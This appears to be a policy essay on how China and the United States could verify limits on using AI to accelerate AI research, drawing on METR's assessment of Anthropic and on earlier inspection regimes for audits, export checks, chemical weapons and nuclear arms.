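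Employees would often know if their company broke a limit on using AI for AI research. If a company had banned AI assistance completely, hundreds of programmers would notice when it came back. They would be much less likely to notice a breach of a partial limit, because most of them would still be using AI legally. Chan and colleagues also expect that automation could put control of AI development into fewer hands, which would leave fewer potential whistleblowers just as the breach became more serious.

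### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's November 2026 assessment shows how much an outsider can learn about research speed with good access. According to a METR statement that Mowshowitz quotes, the evaluators interviewed staff and saw data on pre-training, reinforcement learning, training compute, benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. Lorica (2026) also lists staffing data and employee surveys in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, but notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

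The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. METR compared the index's growth since October 2025 with its growth over the previous year and a half. Bot Mutiny summarises the results:

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
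| The index under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The index with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment for well-specified tasks | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 not surprising |

METR has two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

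These estimates would be hard to use in a treaty. If the two countries limited each developer to 1.5 times its earlier speed, the main estimate would suggest a breach, but the low end of its interval is exactly at the limit. Anthropic's lawyers could point to reasonable analyses that put the company well below the limit. The benchmarks are increasingly saturated, so the next estimate may be worse.

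A limit on using AI for AI research would also require knowing the cause of the acceleration, since a company can speed up its research by hiring better people. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but calls this figure substantially uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change.

AI working entirely by itself still could not make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". So Anthropic would apparently have complied with a ban on *full* self-improvement throughout the period, while its models improved about twice as fast as before.

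### What the redactions imply for a foreign inspector

Anthropic redacted evidence from METR's assessment, including important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Midway through the work, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access.

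A Chinese inspector might still see some of the evidence. METR's staff saw the redacted evidence, and Anthropic stopped them only from publishing it. Anthropic was also acting voluntarily, while a treaty could oblige companies to show more. An inspector might report only whether a company had complied.

But Anthropic, which wants to keep useful information from competitors, has a much stronger reason to keep it from an inspector who reports to a rival government. Even if managed access kept the inspector away from the model's weights, the inspector could still learn which bottleneck Anthropic had solved, or how much a new training method had saved. A Chinese inspector should therefore expect to see less than METR did, as should an American inspector in Beijing.

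Even complete access might not settle a dispute. METR said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. Two rival governments would be less likely to agree on what such evidence meant.

Without inspectors, a rival would have to judge compliance mainly from released models. Mowshowitz argues that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could still see steady progress, with a single jump at Mythos Preview. The acceleration is much clearer when the unreleased models are included. Similarly, an American tester who downloads a Chinese model can measure how capable it is, but cannot tell from the weights whether people or an earlier model came up with the ideas behind it.

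### Could the two sides limit something easier to see?

Because purpose is hard to check, the two governments might instead limit something related to AI research that leaves clearer evidence, such as the computing a company uses internally, the time between models, or published measures of research speed. Each would constrain honest companies somewhat, but a company could meet any of these limits and still continue the research.

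**Internal compute.** A cap could limit the share of chips that a developer uses to run models for its own staff. Chan and colleagues expect automation to shift computing towards this kind of use. The cap would build on chip counts and sampled records. Suppose a company with 200,000 chips accepts a cap of 5 per cent, or 10,000 chips. If its engineers then halve the computing needed for each task, those 10,000 chips do twice as much research. The company could also move research outside the cap by setting up a subsidiary that buys access as an ordinary customer. To catch this, a verifier would need to know who the customers were and what they were doing, so it would again have to establish what the computing was for. Anthropic also decided not to let METR check something close to this division of computing.

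**Delays between models.** The two countries could require AI companies to wait, say, six months between models. If the rule covered only public releases, anyone could check the dates, but a company could use each new model internally as soon as it was ready.

A delay on internal use would do more, because it would interrupt the cycle in which each model speeds up work on the next. Suppose every new model makes research 25 per cent faster. Four new models in a year would make it about 2.4 times as fast, compared with about 1.6 times for two. The real difference would be smaller, since a longer wait allows a bigger improvement with each model. However, the rival could not see when internal use began, and a developer could keep retraining its current model without declaring a new one.

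**Published indicators.** Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of automation and its effects. They are meant to work in combination, because each has weaknesses, and several would be easy to satisfy under a treaty:

- Researcher headcount is partly visible from sites such as LinkedIn. A fall might suggest that AI was replacing people, but Chan and colleagues think headcount could stay high or even rise until automation is nearly complete. A company might therefore show no warning sign even without trying to hide anything.
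- Capital share is the part of research spending that goes on computing. A company that spends $8 billion on computing and $2 billion on staff has a share of 80 per cent. If chip prices halve and it buys the same number, the share drops to 67 per cent although its research has not changed.
- Compute efficiency measures how much less computing a developer needs each year to reach a fixed score. A developer could leave its best methods out of the models it reports on. The measure also does not show how capable the strongest model has become.
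- Permission lists set out what AI systems may do without human approval. A company could keep a strict list and have its staff approve everything within seconds.

Some of the most informative figures are also the most sensitive. Chan and colleagues rate data on how AI influences major decisions, such as whether to launch a training run, as highly sensitive because it would reveal a company's strategy. They suggest that governments collect such figures in confidence, perhaps as totals for the whole industry. A national total would protect individual companies, but it could barely change even if one company accelerated sharply while the others slowed down.

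Indicators would probably be most reliable before any limit depended on them, since companies would have less reason to distort them. Developers in both countries could start publishing a few now, using the same definitions. METR could estimate a doubling only because it had a record of Anthropic's earlier progress. A future agreement would need a similar record for each developer it covered.

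## How the two countries have checked each other before

American officials have read Chinese auditors' files and visited Chinese factories, and international inspectors have worked inside chemical plants in both countries. On cyber theft and nuclear testing, however, each government has had to judge the other from outside. This record only partly supports the assumption, common in writing about AI agreements, that neither government would let the other's inspectors in.

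### The files of Chinese auditors

Any company that sells shares in the United States needs an independent auditor. An American regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), inspects those auditors wherever they are. China resisted these inspections for almost 20 years. In 2009 it restricted foreign access to audit papers on national security grounds. A pilot inspection programme began in 2016 but soon stalled because the PCAOB thought it was seeing too little, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress* (2022).

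Congress responded to Beijing's refusal with a 2020 law that would remove Chinese companies from American stock exchanges if the PCAOB could not inspect their auditors for three years in a row. About 200 companies worth $1.3 trillion were at risk. In August 2022, with the deadline approaching, Beijing signed an agreement to allow inspections.

The PCAOB (2022) insisted on choosing the audits itself, seeing complete papers and questioning the auditors directly. It sent more than 30 staff to Hong Kong for nine weeks, where they examined eight audits by two firms. It deliberately picked types of audit that China had put off limits, such as those of large state-owned companies. It reported that the Chinese authorities withheld nothing.

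Beijing still kept some control over the inspections. Its regulators obtained the audit papers, passed them to the inspectors and took part in interviews. The text of the agreement stayed secret, reportedly at China's request. Restricted data, such as personal information, was "view only", according to Davis Polk's *U.S. and Chinese regulators made progress on PCAOB oversight*. The law firm also expected Chinese companies to help decide whether the papers they gave their auditors contained state secrets. If a company removed a secret at that stage, the secret would never enter the audit file, and inspectors could see the complete file without finding it. Two weeks before the agreement was signed, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange.

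Still, the inspections look genuine. Seven of the eight audits had unacceptable rates of deficiencies, according to Nicodemus in Compliance Week, and a staged visit is unlikely to have produced that result. The arrangement has also lasted. In October 2026 the PCAOB's chair, Demetrios Logothetis, watched inspectors at work in Shanghai, so they no longer operate only from Hong Kong. It was the first trip to the mainland by a head of the regulator, according to Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026).

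Some American officials suspect that China has found ways around the deal. *US SEC's Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance* (Roland, 2026) reported in February that new PCAOB members would look into this. One possible way is for companies to use auditors outside China. The PCAOB's *Financial Statement Auditors*, a speech by a board member, said that most of the roughly 70 mainland companies that had listed in the United States that year used such auditors. These auditors may be easier to inspect, but they may also know less about what their clients are doing in China.

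### Visits to buyers of American goods

The US Commerce Department sends officers abroad to confirm that exported goods are where they should be and that buyers are using them as intended, according to a June audit by the department's internal watchdog (Commerce Department OIG, 2026). Officers may also check goods that needed no export licence, according to the International Trade Administration's *China Country Commercial Guide*. In China, the commerce ministry arranges the visits and its officials accompany the officers.

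China's commerce ministry had a history of obstructing American end-use checks, former American officials said in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Seeing 'Better' End-Use Checks in China* (2022). It had allowed none for more than two years before October 2022. That month Washington set a 60-day limit for completing a check. If officers could not complete one in that time, Washington could put the buyer on the Entity List, which would cut off most of its access to American technology. WSGR's *BIS Announces New End-Use Check Policy* (2022) notes that this applied even if the buyer's government had blocked the visit. Washington also put 31 Chinese organisations, including the memory-chip maker YMTC, on a preliminary warning list.

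The threat worked quickly. American officers completed more than 130 checks in China over the following year, an official said in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change* (2024).

These checks are the closest precedent for counting AI chips. An officer who can check that an American machine tool is still in a Chinese factory could, in principle, do the same for licensed Nvidia chips in a Chinese data centre. But the host knows the date of the visit in advance, and smuggled chips have no declared buyer to visit. Follow-up has also been poor. In an audit a month earlier, the Commerce Department OIG (2026) found that the export bureau lacked detailed procedures for its checks and did not always open an investigation after an unfavourable result.

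The visits also go only one way. China's 2020 export control law lets Beijing verify who uses its controlled exports, and American manufacturers depend on Chinese rare earths. Beijing could therefore ask for visits of its own, which would at least show whether Washington accepts such visits by Chinese officials.

### Chemical inspectors in both countries

The Chemical Weapons Convention applies equally to China and the United States. Both joined in 1997, and inspectors from an international organisation in The Hague have since visited each country many times. They watched the US Army destroy its chemical weapons, a job it finished in 2023. In China, they visit sites where workers recover and destroy chemical weapons that Japan's army abandoned in the Second World War. In both countries, they also inspect chemical factories that make industrial products but could make ingredients for weapons.

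The Chemical Weapons Convention has detailed rules for managed access, which let the host of a short-notice inspection cover sensitive equipment, put away papers and log off computers. The host can also have inspectors pick a few rooms at random instead of seeing them all. Inspectors at a chemical plant can do without the computers because the evidence is in the tanks and pipes, but inspectors at an AI data centre would need access to the computers because those are the evidence.

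Congress added its own limits in 1998. Inspectors may not send samples to a laboratory outside the United States, and the government needs a warrant if a site's owner refuses entry. The president may also refuse any inspection that could threaten national security. No president seems to have used this power, but it lets the United States decide which suspicions foreign inspectors may investigate. The United States could hardly object if China wrote the same clause into an AI agreement.

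Any member can also ask for a challenge inspection in another country. No member did so in the convention's first 25 years, although the United States repeatedly questioned China's compliance. An older dispute suggests that one reason is the risk of being wrong in public. In 1993 the United States insisted that a Chinese cargo ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying chemical weapons ingredients to Iran. Saudi officials searched the ship in port with American advisers present and found none. The United States refused to apologise, and Chinese officials were still citing the episode decades later.

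### The 2015 pledge on commercial hacking

In September 2015, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for its own companies. The United States had been preparing sanctions, which probably helped bring about the deal. The deal gave neither side access to the other's systems, so the best public evidence of compliance came from American security firms, which investigate break-ins at their clients.

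The evidence was encouraging at first. By June 2016 the firm FireEye was reporting that the intrusions it attributed to groups in China had fallen by about 90 per cent in two years. But much of that fall came before the pledge, and FireEye thought that Xi's military reforms and earlier American indictments had contributed. Another firm, CrowdStrike, saw attempted intrusions at seven technology and drug companies in the three weeks after the pledge.

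A count of detected intrusions also doesn't distinguish fewer intrusions from better-hidden ones. Suppose hackers break into 120 companies a month and security firms detect 60, or half. Later the hackers break into only 30 a month, but more carefully, and the firms detect six, or one in five. Detected intrusions have fallen by 90 per cent, but actual intrusions have fallen by 75 per cent.

The purpose of a break-in was even harder to establish. Both governments spy on foreign companies for security reasons, which the pledge allowed, and a break-in looks the same whether the stolen design goes to an air force or a manufacturer. By late 2018 American officials were openly saying that China had broken its promise, and they charged two men with hacking dozens of companies in association with China's Ministry of State Security. Reaching that point took three years, and the evidence was enough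 for an indictment but did not get Beijing to admit anything. Any limit on using AI for AI research would face the same difficulty in establishing purpose.

### The tremor of June 2020

China and the United States signed the treaty banning all nuclear tests in 1996, but neither has ratified it and it is not in force. Both say they still observe a moratorium on testing. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes the network of about 300 sensor stations that monitors the world for the waves and airborne particles a test produces.

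In February 2026 the US State Department accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. American officials pointed to a magnitude 2.75 tremor near China's Lop Nur test site, recorded by a station in Kazakhstan about 720 kilometres away. They said China had muffled its tests, which is usually done by exploding the device in a large underground cavity. China denied the accusation. The organisation that runs the network confirmed that the station had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart, but it could not say what had caused them. The network can reliably detect explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and these events were far below that level.

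A common formula for explosions in hard rock shows why the data could not settle the matter:

magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in thousands of tonnes)

A magnitude of 2.75 gives a yield of about 5 tonnes, which could be an ordinary industrial blast. But a large cavity can weaken the signal by a factor of up to about 70, so the explosion could have been nearly 400 tonnes. Although the formula for converting magnitude to yield is rough for events this small, the reading is compatible with a small earthquake, a mining blast or a nuclear test of the size Washington alleged.

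Satellite images add a little evidence. Wasil and colleagues cite pictures of new tunnelling and drilling at Lop Nur, which suggest that China is maintaining or expanding the site but do not show that it has carried out a nuclear test there. Inspectors at the site could look for radioactive gas, but the treaty that would allow such inspections cannot take effect until several more countries ratify it, including the United States and China.

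Both governments can rely on the monitoring network to detect large nuclear explosions without inspectors, because these explosions shake the ground thousands of kilometres away, whether or not the country responsible cooperates. AI training runs don't produce a similarly distinctive signal.

### From satellites to resident inspectors

The United States and the Soviet Union began in 1972 with limits that satellites could check. They capped missile launchers, since silos and submarines are large, slow to build and visible from above. Each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide launchers from them. Satellites could not count the warheads on each missile, and the first agreement did not limit that number.

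The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned a whole class of weapon, and satellites alone could not verify it. A Soviet factory at Votkinsk had made the banned SS-20 and was still making the SS-25, a permitted missile with a similar-looking stage. American inspectors therefore lived beside the factory for 13 years and checked what came out of the gate. Soviet inspectors, and later Russian ones, did the same at a rocket plant in Utah.

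The United States was also nervous about letting inspectors in. It had demanded the right to inspect almost anywhere at short notice. When the Soviet Union showed that it would agree, American intelligence agencies and defence companies realised that Soviet inspectors would gain the same right, and the United States backed down.

The Americans installed an X-ray scanner at Votkinsk to look inside missile containers, but Soviet officials worried that it would record more than the treaty allowed. In March 1990, several missiles left the plant unscanned while the two sides were still arguing about how to use the scanner.

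Baker finds no known major failures in the strongest of these nuclear monitoring systems, but does find them in weaker ones, especially those that concentrated on declared sites and missed undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building a bomb despite inspections. Governments usually accepted strong systems only after trying weaker ones. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, allowed inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range missiles, which mattered more. Baker concludes that, with enough preparation, verifying rules on AI training would be no harder than what governments managed in nuclear arms control.

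That conclusion is plausible for the United States, which has undergone such inspections, but less so for China, which has never accepted them for its nuclear weapons.

### Why China keeps its nuclear forces secret

Chinese officials argue that the countries with the largest arsenals should disarm first. In July 2020 the diplomat Fu Cong said that China would happily join talks with the United States and Russia if Washington cut its arsenal to China's level. By common estimates, China then had about 5.5 per cent as many warheads as the United States.

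China also argues that publishing numbers helps the stronger side. A small nuclear force can deter an attack only if some of it would survive a first strike, which is more likely if the enemy doesn't know how many missiles there are or where to find them. Beijing prefers to be open about its intentions, and points to its promise never to use nuclear weapons first. Outsiders cannot check that promise or the 1998 detargeting pledge.

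The case for keeping China's nuclear arsenal secret has weakened as the arsenal has roughly doubled since 2020. That case applies only partly to AI, because China doesn't need hidden data centres to deter an attack, and the largest data centres are visible anyway. It would be stronger if an AI agreement threatened violators with sabotage or air strikes, as MIRI's draft does.

### What each government has accepted

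| Kind of access | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| International inspectors at chemical plants | Yes | Yes, but the president can refuse |
| International inspectors at some civil nuclear sites | Yes | Yes |
| The rival's officials reading auditors' files | Yes, since 2022 | No comparable Chinese inspections |
| The rival's officials checking exported goods | Yes, with interruptions | No comparable Chinese visits |
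| The rival's inspectors at missile plants or bases | No | Yes, from the Soviet Union and later Russia |

The United States has accepted more intrusive inspections than China has, but only in exchange for equal access to Soviet and Russian sites. China has allowed American officials into its companies when refusing would have meant losing markets or technology. Only international organisations have inspected both countries under the same rules.

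Neither government appears to have said publicly whether it would accept inspectors for AI. The closest American statement came in September, when Treasury Secretary Bessent said Washington wants more transparency "between the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world" (Sedensky 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). He did not say what form that transparency should take. In November, according to ChinaTechNews.com, he spoke of a warning channel and an exchange of testing methods, neither of which needs an inspector.

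Beijing has been equally quiet. In July 2026 a commission that advises the US Congress on China asked to meet leaders of the Chinese AI industry during a trip that *US party heads to China to examine national security implications* (2026) described as fact-finding. It failed to get meetings with some leading technology companies, and a state-run news site reported this under a mocking headline, as 王 (2026) did in *The Uninvited Inspectors*. This is weak evidence about official inspections, because the commission had no right to inspect anything and had recently urged tighter export controls on China. What follows about AI inspections is therefore inferred from the older cases.

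### What would be different in a data centre

Commercial secrets don't have to rule out inspection. China let the US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), read sensitive audit papers, with a "view only" rule for the most delicate data. But the PCAOB could keep copies of most papers, and it doesn't compete with the companies whose audits it examines. An inspector in an AI laboratory might report to a government that wants its own developers to catch up. Counting chips and reading power meters would carry less risk of exposing secrets.

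Software is also much easier to steal than a missile. A Soviet inspector in Utah could measure a rocket motor but could not carry it away, whereas the weights of a model with three trillion parameters would fit on one portable hard drive. Any inspection agreement would have to bar visitors from bringing electronics into the building or getting access to the network. Guards can enforce these rules while inspectors count chips, but checking the workload requires some connection to the machines.

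Both governments would want to exempt halls that run military or intelligence work, a problem familiar to chemical inspectors, and the American law of 1998 offers a model for doing so. In a data centre, such an exemption could make the rule ineffective. If a country with a million chips exempted a tenth of them, those 100,000 chips could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about a month.

The argument over the Votkinsk scanner would return in a worse form, because the scanner stood at the factory gate, while some of the devices proposed for AI would sit inside the server rack. China's complaint about the H20 chip shows how readily it suspects hidden functions in American hardware. The two countries found a partial answer to this kind of problem around 1980, when Chinese technicians began running stations in western China that monitored Soviet missile tests with American equipment. Both governments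 shared the data. The arrangement worked because both wanted to watch a third country. For AI, the side under inspection could also operate the equipment, but the other side would need to be able to test it. Shih and colleagues include mutually trusted research on verification methods among their concerns, and jointly built devices would be an obvious place to start.

Leverage might be the hardest part to reproduce. Washington could license the sale of Nvidia chips to a Chinese company on the condition that American officers can visit and count them. That would combine the export checks with the kind of threat used to gain access to the auditors' files, and Beijing has accepted both before. Chinese companies would have less reason to take the offer as Huawei makes more chips, and Congress may ban the sales before then. The arrangement also wouldn't let China inspect the chips in Memphis.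 To do that, Beijing would have to ask for access in return or propose an international inspectorate like the one in The Hague.
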